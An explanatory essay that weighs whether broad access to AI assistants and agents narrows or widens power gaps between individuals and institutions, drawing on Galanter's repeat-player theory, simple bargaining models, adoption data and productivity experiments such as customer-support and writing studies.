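# Does broad access to AI assistants equalize or amplify power between individuals and institutions?

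## What would it mean for AI to shift power between individuals and institutions?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft documents and give advice on request. A tenant can use one to write to a landlord about a deposit, a patient can use one to appeal an insurer's refusal to pay, and a worker can use one to fix code or prepare for a salary negotiation. Until recently, most people paid a professional for that kind of help or did without it. But landlords, insurers, employers and governments use the same technology, often across thousands of cases, and it is not obvious whether individuals or institutions gain more.

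*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sets out both possibilities for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal on someone's behalf, such as filing a form or haggling over a price. Widely available agents could give people expertise that used to be expensive, but unequal access to good agents could add to the advantages of those who already have the most. The answer may well differ between kinds of relationship, so it helps to separate them first.

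### Three gaps

People who argue about AI and equality often treat three different gaps as one. The first is between stronger and weaker workers doing the same task. The second is between a worker and an employer, who bargain over pay, hours and the job itself. The third is between an institution and a person who has a single dispute with it, such as a patient with an unpaid hospital bill.

Suppose two people answer customer emails, one resolving ten an hour and the other fifteen. An assistant lifts the slower worker to fourteen and does nothing for the faster one. This narrowing of the gap between workers is called skill compression. Neither worker earns more, though, and the employer now gets 29 answers an hour for wages that used to buy 25. The faster worker may have lost bargaining power, because the employer could now hire a less experienced replacement with little loss of output. The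 slower worker may have gained some, if other firms become willing to hire people with the same level of experience. Skill compression alone doesn't determine how the employer and the two workers divide the extra output.

How long the compression will last is also uncertain. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies of firms in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but in all of them a person was using the tool. They think it far from clear that the effect would persist with agents that manage whole workflows with little human input.

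An assistant might help every patient write an appeal letter as good as the best letter-writer's. That would equalize patients with one another, but if the insurer still approves the same number of appeals, patients as a group will have gained nothing.

### Where bargaining power comes from

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of what is in dispute. Much of it comes from a party's outside option, which is what that party gets if it walks away without a deal. Muthoo's *Outside Options* gives the example of an economist who negotiates pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university has to pay at least as much as the second. Game Theory 101, a lecture course, adds that people often fail to use their outside options as leverage. An assistant could plausibly help by telling a worker what other employers pay.

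Time and information matter too. *Bargaining theory with applications* (Muthoo, 1999) includes impatience, the risk that talks break down and unequal information among the factors that determine who gets what. A tenant who needs the old deposit to pay for the next flat can't hold out for long, while the landlord usually can. The landlord may also know how many tenants give up after one refusal, which no single tenant knows.

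The right to sue is a special kind of outside option because it can be used to impose a settlement on the other side. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, models bargainers who can do this through legal, military or political power, but only at a cost. The higher the cost, the less the option is worth to the person who holds it. A cheap assistant could therefore change the balance most directly by lowering the cost of suing. However, *The Psychology of Negotiation Alternatives*, a review of the research, finds that the strength of people's alternatives leaves much of the variation in negotiation outcomes unexplained.

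### Galanter's repeat players

The best-known account of why institutions do well in disputes is the legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Galanter considered the parties before the legal rules. He divided parties into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who handle many similar cases. An accident victim is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. A pure repeat player expects more cases to come, has little at stake in any one of them and has the money to pursue its long-run interests.

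Some of the advantages come from experience. The repeat player writes the standard contract, demands the deposit and keeps the records before any dispute exists. It has specialists on hand, so a new case costs little to start. Its staff know the court clerks. It also has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats to fight more believable.

Institutions can also bear risk more easily than individuals. An insurer facing 1,000 separate claims of $2,000, each with an even chance of success, can expect to pay about $1 million, and the total will typically land within about 3% of that. Each claimant gets either $2,000 or nothing. The insurer can therefore treat each claim as a $1,000 expense, while a claimant who badly needs the money may accept much less than $1,000 to avoid the chance of losing.

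Repeat players can also choose which cases to settle and which to fight. Galanter describes how American car manufacturers could settle disputes with their dealers when the facts favoured the dealer and litigate when the facts favoured the manufacturer, so that judges mostly saw cases likely to produce rules the manufacturers wanted. A manufacturer might reasonably spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its future conduct, while a dealer who had lost a franchise wanted the money. Repeat players also lobby for favourable rules and can pay to see that officials enforce them.

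Galanter did not equate repeat players with the rich. A homeless alcoholic whom the police arrest every month is a repeat player with few of these advantages. A one-time claimant also has one advantage, the freedom to fight as hard as they like without fearing that the opponent will retaliate in a later case.

The argument also applies outside court. A tenant depends on one landlord, but the landlord has many tenants and can lose any one of them without much harm. Galanter saw the same imbalance between employees and employers, and between policyholders and insurers.

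In *Afterword*, a follow-up published the next year, Galanter drew on a study of civil courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Businesses and government bodies won completely in 65% of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals won completely in 20% of the cases they brought against businesses and government. Organizations also sued far more often, so out of every hundred cases filed, 26 ended in total victory for an organization over an individual and about three in the reverse. Organizations did better within almost every common type of case, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because they brought stronger cases, such as plain unpaid debts. Galanter still warned that he had no direct evidence that the advantages he listed had caused the pattern. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, a later paper, reports a similar ranking, with governments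 generally doing better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals.

In 1999, *A Classic at 25* raised the more basic objection that success in court has relatively little to do with why powerful parties do so well in social life. This seems right, and Galanter partly conceded it in a footnote, suggesting that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents never complain. AI's largest effects could therefore be on disputes that never reach a judge, where they are hardest to measure.

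### When a claim is worth bringing

Why do so many people not complain? Often because it would cost more than it would bring in. Let V be the amount at stake, p the claimant's chance of winning and c the cost of pursuing the claim to the end. Someone who cares only about the average result should pursue it if

p × V > c

A tenant with an even chance of recovering a $2,000 deposit has a claim worth $1,000 on average. If a lawyer and lost working days would cost $1,500, the tenant loses $500 on average by suing, and a landlord who knows this can ignore the tenant's letters. If an AI assistant brings the cost down to $100, suing is worth $900 on average, so the threat to sue becomes credible and the landlord has a reason to settle.

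The size of the settlement depends on the landlord's costs as well. Call the cost of a defence d, and let it be $1,500. The tenant should refuse anything under $900. The landlord should be willing to pay up to $2,500, which is the $1,000 a trial would cost on average in damages plus the $1,500 for the defence. If they split the difference they settle at $1,700. In general the midpoint is

p × V + (d − c) / 2

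so what counts is the difference between the two sides' costs. If the landlord's own software then cuts the cost of a defence to $100, the midpoint drops to $1,000. The tenant is still $1,000 better off than when suing made no sense. But the landlord has taken back $700 of what the tenant would have gained from being the only one with an assistant.

The example makes the tenant's position look better than it is in a few ways. Drafting is only part of c. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the fee for filing a federal civil case at $405, about double the median in state courts, and no assistant can lower it. A total of $100 is more realistic for an insurer's internal appeal than for most lawsuits. A tenant who wins may also never be paid. Galanter cites a survey of 195 successful individuals in two Manhattan small claims courts, in which only half of those with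 a judgment collected it. And a landlord with 500 tenants may refuse to settle even when settling is cheaper, because word of one payment could prompt many more claims.

The example also exaggerates what AI adds, because some people whose claims fail the test had leverage before AI. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) points out that claimants pay the costs of a lawsuit over time. If the tenant's $1,500 is split into two stages of $750, then once the tenant has paid for the first, finishing costs $750 and brings in $1,000 on average, so the tenant will finish. A landlord who foresees this may settle early. *Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007) replies that this result depends heavily on the bargaining procedure Bebchuk assumed, and that it fails if the two sides take turns making offers. But *Negative Expected-Value Suits*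 (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists other ways such claims can lead to a settlement, such as when one side knows more than the other or when the defendant must spend money before the claimant does. The condition is therefore best read as a rough guide.

A claim breaks even when the chance of winning is c / V, the cost of bringing it divided by the amount at stake. If the claim costs $1,500 to bring, the tenant needs a 75% chance of winning, but at $100 a 5% chance is enough. Cheap help therefore makes good claims worth bringing, but also many bad ones.

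### Two hypotheses

The case for equalizing is that institutions already had most of what an assistant offers. A large insurer had lawyers, templates and knowledge of the deadlines. A patient had none of these, so the same tool should help the patient more. Galanter expected a large increase in legal services for poorer people to have a similar effect, lowering their costs, removing their opponents' advantage in expertise and leading to more outcomes in their favour. He also quotes a lawyer for the poor who thought that a welfare department could buy off one claimant without changing its practice, but that a thousand claims would force it to change. Sharp and colleagues add that AI agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers, negotiate for consumers and pursue benefits that people don't know they are owed.

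The case for amplification begins with the advantages that an assistant doesn't remove. Galanter thought specialist lawyers for one-time claimants could close the gap in expertise, but the repeat player would still design the transaction, spread its risks and influence the rules. An assistant seems unlikely to do better than a specialist lawyer on those points. Institutions also have more data and can afford more and better agents. They control much of the procedure too. An insurer, for example, chooses the appeal form, decides whether a person reads the appeal, and can automate the original denials.

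Crowded courts may also favour institutions. By Shah and Levy's count, people without lawyers brought about 11% of federal civil cases for many years and 16.8% in 2025. The number of judges has not risen to match. Galanter argues that an overloaded court protects whoever already holds the money, because delay makes an eventual award worth less and pushes claimants to settle.

These hypotheses can both be true, for different gaps or at different times. Telling them apart requires distinguishing individuals' absolute gains from their gains relative to the institution. Suppose a worker produces $50,000 of value a year and earns $40,000. With an assistant, the worker produces $60,000 and pay rises by $2,000 to $42,000. The worker is better off, but the employer's margin has grown from $10,000 to $18,000 and the worker's share has fallen from 80% to 70%. Someone who cares about living standards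 can reasonably welcome this, but it still shifts power towards the employer. That may affect the next negotiation, because what a party can claim depends on its power relative to the other side's (*Power dynamics in negotiation*, 2005).

Evidence that AI equalizes power would therefore be wages that keep pace with the output it adds, or institutions paying a larger share of valid claims, after they have had time to respond. If output rises while pay stays flat, or people file more claims but receive no more money, that would be evidence that AI amplifies existing differences in power. Faster drafting and better letters are consistent with either hypothesis.

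This is hard to study because researchers have to wait for institutions to respond. A researcher can give assistants to 500 randomly chosen claimants and measure how much more they recover than 500 claimants without them. The difference is good evidence of an absolute gain, but an insurer with a million customers has no reason to change its procedures over 500 letters. It will change them when everyone has an assistant, and by then there will be no group without assistants to compare with.

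An institution's response can be large enough to leave individuals worse off. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $2,000 each year, and 10% of the patients appeal, all successfully. Assistants then raise the share who appeal to 40%, while the insurer's new software raises the number of wrongful denials to 300. If every appeal still succeeds, 120 patients win instead of ten. But the number of wrongly denied claims that stay unpaid rises from 90 to 180, and patients' total losses rise from $180,000 to $360,000 a year.

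## How broad is access to AI assistants, and who has the better ones?

AI assistants can't equalize power for people who lack them or don't use them. Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, as TechSpot reported in *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

Other estimates differ because researchers count different things. Microsoft estimated from its own product data that 33.0% of people aged 15 to 64 in the US used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months.

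### Who uses AI assistants

AI use varies widely with income. In the census survey, which USAFacts summarized in *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), 40.2% of households earning under $25,000 had used AI, compared with 76.7% of those earning $150,000 or more. Use also rose with education, from 29.6% among people who hadn't finished high school to 46.1% among those with a diploma. The income figures are more than a year old, and they probably overstate the gap between individuals, since richer households often have more members and a household counts if just one of them has used AI.

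The same survey asked what people used AI for in mid-2025. Searching for information was the most common answer, at 35.1%. Only 4.5% said they had used AI instead of hiring a person, which is the use that matters most for someone who can't afford a lawyer.

Young people use assistants far more than old people. In February 2026, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Older people are catching up. The share of them using ChatGPT nearly doubled from 10% a year earlier, while the share of the youngest group rose three points, although Pew changed the wording of its question in between. The gap could matter a good deal in insurance disputes, because older people tend to have more medical bills.

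The gender gap in chatbot use has mostly closed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that early users were disproportionately male, but that the difference had narrowed greatly by July 2025. Park (2026) reported in *The Gender Gap in AI* that by October 2026 similar shares of American men and women used chatbots, though men used them more often and women were more sceptical of AI's effect on their lives. Some of the remaining difference may therefore be a choice, and Sharp and colleagues rightly warn against treating every disparity in use as a sign of a barrier.

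AI use varies about as much with where people live as with what they earn. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones.

The differences between countries are larger still. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI. The rate was 28.8% in the Global North, Microsoft's grouping of mostly richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, according to *微软报告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's latest figures. In the first half of 2025 the rates were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap has widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a growing divide. In relative terms it has barely changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups and the North's rate is still about 1.8 times the South's.

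Part of the gap comes from unequal internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates of AI use by these figures suggests very roughly 31% of people online in the North used AI, against 23% in the South. Getting everyone online would therefore help a lot but wouldn't close the gap. Language is another obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for training AI.

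Use of Anthropic's Claude models shows a similar split. Anthropic found in 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use, which implies roughly 60% more use in a country twice as rich, though this is only a correlation. Anthropic (2026) found in its Economic Index report that by March 2026 the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of per-capita use, up from 45%, while within the United States the share of the ten heaviest-using states had fallen from 40% to 38%. Access seems to be evening out more within the US than between countries.

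### What a person gets for $20 a month

The number of people who have an AI assistant doesn't show how much their access differs. Sharp and colleagues describe access to AI agents along three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can use at least one agent, given its price, the local infrastructure, the law and their own skills. Quality is how capable each agent is, and quantity is how many agents someone can run.

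Availability is mainly a problem for individuals, because a large insurer or landlord already has the money, internet connection and staff. It has improved quickly. When Sharp and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, they thought capable agents were still difficult to use, because a working agent needs a lot of software around the underlying model and few companies supplied it. Since then, OpenAI and Meta have both offered agents to consumers. OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They compete with Meta's Muse, which Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*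 (2026).

A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, or about 1% of the income of a household earning $25,000, which is enough to deter some people. But someone with a single claim doesn't need an agent all year. A tenant who wants a $2,000 deposit back can subscribe for a month or two and then cancel, for much less than most lawyers charge for an hour.

It is harder to establish what better agents cost and how much better they are. Sharp and colleagues divide quality into several parts, including speed, reliability and how aggressive or agreeable an agent tends to be. They think two parts are likely to matter most for inequality: core intelligence, meaning an agent's knowledge and its ability to reason and plan, and tool use, meaning how well it can work with outside software and databases. They expect companies to attract users with cheap basic agents and to charge more for better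 planning, more reliable work or a wider set of tools. They predict that this will lead to broad access to basic systems and continuing inequality in the most valuable uses, but they note that researchers still need to measure the performance gap between free and premium agents.

Ordinary subscribers and large companies may have access to models of fairly similar core intelligence, because the leading laboratories sell strong models to both. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. A model that nobody outside the laboratory can use widens the gap between the laboratories and everyone else, but it gives an insurer no advantage over a patient. The insurer could gain one if a laboratory released its best model only to large businesses.

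### Data and permission

Institutions seem to have the clearest lead in tool use. An insurer can connect an agent to its claims records, while a patient's agent has only the patient's letters and public information. Even if both agents ran the same model, the insurer's would have far more information about how a dispute over a claim is likely to go.

The patient's agent may also need the other side's permission to act. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites keep out agents sent by their own users. Some use technical barriers. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* have restricted automated access in their terms of service, and the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. Amazon has also sued Perplexity, an AI company, over its agent, and the court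 has issued a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues think a standard is forming that requires an agent to have authorization from the platform as well as from the user.

An institution's agent faces no such obstacle on the institution's own systems. If a landlord takes complaints only through an online portal that blocks agents, the tenant has to fill in the form by hand while the landlord's software handles the reply. The tenant can still ask an assistant what to write, but loses the time an agent would have saved, which is much of the difference between an agent and an ordinary chatbot.

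Bots can overload servers and copy data on a huge scale, so websites have reason to block them. In 2000 a court ordered an auction-comparison company to stop crawling eBay, where its crawler was generating about 1.5% of daily traffic. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent can be limited to what its user could already do. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms and only as far as necessary. That seems reasonable when an agent files a single complaint for a tenant, but it's less clear how a platform should treat ten thousand agents that each do something a user is entitled to do. Blocking is also imperfect, because users can let an agent control a browser where they are already logged in.

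### Why many agents resemble a workforce

A better tool, such as a faster word processor, speeds up the one task a person is doing, but AI agents can work on several tasks at once. Someone who runs 20 agents can have one search for past rulings, another check a hospital bill line by line and a third draft the appeal, all while the person is asleep. Sharp and colleagues therefore compare running many agents to directing a distributed workforce. The person becomes a manager who sets goals, divides up the work and checks the results.

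Anthropic's staff are an extreme example. By August 2026, AI agents there worked six interactive hours for every hour employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Anthropic makes the agents and has reorganized its work around them, so most employers are presumably well behind. But the use of agents is growing fast elsewhere. Microsoft counted 83,000 agent-related pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on its GitHub platform in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

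Having many agents is more useful to someone with many disputes. A tenant with one claim soon runs out of useful work to give them. A landlord with 500 tenants could assign an agent to each tenancy to watch for late rent, draft notices and answer complaints every day. Galanter's repeat players got much the same advantage from keeping specialists on hand, but agents cost much less.

Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. They also cite research in which the outputs of very similar agents increasingly overlapped, which limits the benefit of adding more. A few agents built on different models can do better than a larger group of near-copies, which helps people who can only afford a few.

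Human attention is the other limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An institution can hire people to check this output, build software to monitor the agents, or check less and let errors through. When those errors are wrongful denials or mistaken bills, claimants bear much of the cost.

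### When a good-enough assistant is enough

One reply is that AI keeps getting cheaper, so nearly everyone will soon have a good enough assistant. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen this argument because no single company can withdraw them or raise their price.

Sharp and colleagues are cautious about how far open weights help, because once the model is free, computing power, engineering and expertise become the scarce inputs, and richer users have more of all of them. A tenant who tried to run a large model at home would face this problem, but any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, and competition between hosts should hold down the price of a basic assistant. A tenants' union or legal aid office could also run one for everybody it serves. For poorer countries, *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from the World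 Bank, recommends cheap "small AI" built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages. Better language support seems to bring in users. Twelve of the 15 economies where use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, and Microsoft thinks improvements in Asian languages were one of the main causes.

Falling prices don't remove an institution's lead. Suppose an agent costs $1 for each attempt at a task, and a tenant can spend $20 while a landlord can spend $2,000. The tenant gets 20 attempts and the landlord gets 2,000. If the price falls to 10 cents, the tenant gets 200 and the landlord gets 20,000, which is still 100 times as many. But if preparing the tenant's claim properly takes 50 attempts, the tenant can now afford to prepare it and couldn't before.

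Whether this is enough depends on how the dispute is decided. In some disputes the claimant only has to meet a fixed standard. If q is the quality of the claimant's case and t is the standard, the claimant wins whenever

q ≥ t

and it makes no difference how good the institution's agent is. In others the two sides compete directly, and a simple model gives the claimant a share of

q / (q + r)

where r is the quality of the institution's case. Let q start at 1 and r at 4, so that the claimant gets 20%. If AI makes both sides four times better, q is 4 and r is 16, and the claimant still gets 20%. But if the dispute had turned on a fixed standard of 3, the claimant would have gone from losing to winning.

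Some tasks are close to the fixed-standard case, such as applying for a benefit with clear eligibility rules, disputing a duplicate hospital charge, or demanding a deposit after the landlord has missed the legal deadline for returning it. A free assistant may well be enough for these, provided it gets the rules right. The people who rely on it most will often have nobody else to ask, so they are the most exposed when it makes a mistake or stops working.

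Having a better assistant than others matters more in negotiating a price or salary, in lawsuits where the facts are disputed, and in competition for a limited number of jobs or flats. Sharp and colleagues think differences between agents could directly worsen outcomes for the weaker party in a negotiation. Skill in using an assistant also matters, even when everyone has the same one.

Many disputes fall somewhere in between, and the institution often has some control over where. An insurer that starts to receive thousands of competent appeals can ask for more documents or shorten its own deadlines, within legal limits. This raises t in the model, so an assistant that was good enough last year may no longer be, even though it works as well as before.

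## When does AI help weaker workers catch up?

The idea that AI helps weaker workers most comes largely from studies of models released before 2025. In those studies, people who did badly without an assistant usually gained more from one than people who already did well. Those models are now several generations old, so the studies are better evidence about why gaps narrow than about how much AI helps today.

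### Passing on what the best workers do

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave about 1,600 of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

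Managers decided who got the tool and when, so the study wasn't a randomized trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how much each worker's output changed after they got the tool with how much output changed over the same months among workers without it. A pilot in which the company chose about 25 users at random gave similar results.

Workers with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The least skilled fifth, judged by their earlier speed, success rate and customer satisfaction, resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New workers also improved faster with the tool. With two months' experience, they did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

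Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose among the top third of workers as well as among weaker ones. If the weaker workers had improved only because they were recovering from a bad few months before getting the tool, the strongest workers should have got worse after their unusually good months.

Their explanation is that the tool spread the habits of the best workers. The company that built it trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those by top performers. For example, the best support workers tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, and the tool could prompt a novice to do the same. Top performers would already have most of the habits it suggested.

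Several findings fit this account. After the tool arrived, weaker and stronger workers wrote more alike, and the weaker workers' writing changed more. The tool also saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which were common enough for it to learn but too rare for many workers to have learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the evidence on writing as only suggestive, because what workers write in a chat also depends on what the customer asks.

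The best evidence that workers learned something comes from times when the tool crashed. During these outages, workers who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The improvement was larger after more months of use, and appeared among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, though, and the data for them cover only how long chats took, not whether the worker solved the problem.

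A later trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern with one important difference. For four weeks in early 2024, the company randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026). The assistant used Alibaba's own Qwen models to diagnose a customer's problem and suggest a solution.

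Customers rated the chats from one to five. The assistant raised the ratings of the weakest fifth of workers by 0.81 points and lowered those of the strongest fifth by 0.28. Among workers who had it, the gap between the two groups shrank by more than half, but about a sixth of the narrowing came from the strongest workers' ratings falling. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way top workers handled several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply.

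Customers were happier on average, but they were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what support staff could offer hadn't changed. Such rules also limit how much an assistant can help customers, since it can make a hesitant customer sound confident but can't make the company's refund policy more generous.

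### Writing, consulting and coding

Weaker workers can also catch up by handing in what the model wrote, without learning anything from the best workers. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals to do two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). After the first task, a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

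ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale. People with high grades kept them and finished about ten minutes sooner. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it, so people who started ahead were less likely to stay ahead when the group had ChatGPT.

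Most users hardly changed what ChatGPT gave them. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and those who spent longer didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders assess ChatGPT's raw output, and the users' work scored no higher.

A simple model shows why this narrows the gap. Suppose a person would score q alone, the AI model's own answer would score m, and a share w of the final answer comes from the AI. The person then scores roughly

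(1 − w) × q + w × m

Suppose a weak writer scores 3 alone, a strong writer scores 5, and the AI's answer scores 5. If both paste the whole answer, both score 5. If both use the AI for half the answer, they score 4 and 5. When two people take the same share, w, of their answers from the AI, the gap between their scores shrinks by that share, however good the AI is.

Whether a strong writer gains or loses by pasting the AI's answer depends on its quality. If the answer is worth only 4, the writer drops from 5 to 4. This may partly explain what happened to the best support workers in the GPT-3 study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them accepted an adequate AI reply when they could have written a better one.

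Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) are a harder test because the firm hires only about 1% of applicants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 758 of them, using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half worked on problems chosen because GPT-4 could handle them. These consultants first developed an idea for a new drink without AI, and were then given 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. For the shoe tasks, a randomly chosen third worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short guide to using it.

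Human graders gave the work done without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10. The average was 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the guide. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked 25% faster. Those in the bottom half on the first task improved by about 43%, and those in the top half by 17%, according to a summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

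That split probably overstates how much more the weaker consultants gained. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare each half's work with AI to its earlier work on the drink problem. Some people in the bottom half presumably just started badly and would have done better on the next task even without AI.

Scores varied more among consultants with GPT-4 alone (standard deviation 0.61 points) than among those without AI (0.45). AI may have reduced the advantage of consultants who started ahead while creating new differences, perhaps in how well people used it.

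The evidence on coding is noisier. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The assistants suggested completions for code as developers wrote it, a much narrower job than today's coding agents do. Developers who used them finished 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

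Less experienced developers gained more from the assistants, and Cui and colleagues found they were also more likely to adopt them. At Alibaba, the weakest fifth of workers used the assistant in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth. The gap may therefore have narrowed in company trials partly because stronger workers chose to use the tools less. In coding, at least, it could widen again if experienced developers start to use the tools as much as beginners do.

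### The same problem for people with different schooling

All of these studies compared people in fairly similar jobs, or with similar education. Even the BCG consultants in the bottom half were highly educated. This leaves open whether AI helps people with much less schooling, who also use it least, catch up with everyone else.

Cruces and colleagues designed a randomized trial to find out. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Of these, 520 had finished high school but completed less than half of a further course, and the other 654 had more education.

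Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply, explaining what had gone wrong and what to do about it, and could earn gift cards worth up to about $18 for a good answer. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after a short tutorial.

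An AI model graded every reply ten times against a detailed marking scheme, which gave two thirds of the weight to content and the rest to writing. An AI grader could favour a certain style in AI-assisted work, so two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the assistant. Their grades agreed closely with the model's.

After the main task, everyone answered a few more questions about the same problem without using AI. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations from the average for people with less schooling and no assistant.

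| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, less schooling | 0.00 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Main task, more schooling | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| **Gap on the main task** | **0.55** | **0.14** | |
| Follow-up without AI, less schooling | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up without AI, more schooling | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| **Gap on the follow-up** | **0.30** | **0.20** | |

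The assistant closed about 75% of the gap between people with less and more schooling on the main task. It raised the share who found the root cause of the problem from 50% to 84% among people with less schooling, and from 65% to 88% among those with more. People with less schooling who used the assistant also did far better than people with more schooling who worked without it.

The 75% figure is imprecise. People with less schooling gained 0.41 standard deviations more than the others, but the plausible range is about 0.17 to 0.65, so the assistant could have closed between a third of the gap and all of it. Cruces and colleagues also suspect that 13% of the people without the assistant secretly used AI, while 16% of those who had it didn't use it. Both would make the measured gains from access smaller than the gains from actual use.

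The two groups used the assistant about equally often, sending nearly three messages each on average. But people with more schooling gave it more detailed instructions and were ten percentage points less likely to paste its whole answer into their reply. Cruces and colleagues think such differences help explain why some of the gap remained.

The assistant was also easier to use in the trial than it often would be in real life, because the researchers had already loaded the boss's report into it. A patient who wants to challenge a hospital bill has to realize that the assistant needs the itemized bill and the insurance policy, and then get hold of them.

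### Better answers and lasting skill

A person can hand in a much better answer without becoming much better at the task. In the follow-up, participants explained the root cause in their own words and answered two multiple-choice questions. Those with less schooling did slightly better if they had used the assistant earlier, but they still scored 0.20 standard deviations below people with more schooling who had also used it. That gap was slightly smaller than the one among people who never had the assistant, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

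Cruces and colleagues found no sign that people in either group who had used the assistant understood the problem less well, on average, than those who had worked through it alone. Their understanding might have been worse if the assistant had simply done the thinking for them.

However, the averages hide a large difference between users. Among people who asked for help with most of the task, faster and slower workers scored almost the same on the main task (1.97 and 1.88 standard deviations), but on the follow-up the faster group scored 0.07 and the slower group 0.73. It seems likely that the slower group read and thought about the assistant's answer, while many in the faster group just passed it on. But participants chose how long to spend, so the slower group may also have been more careful to begin with.

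The follow-up came immediately after the main task and concerned the same problem, so it doesn't test lasting skill: someone could do well by remembering what the assistant had said. The outages in the customer service study are more informative about lasting skill, because those workers had used their tool for months and were dealing with new customers when it failed.

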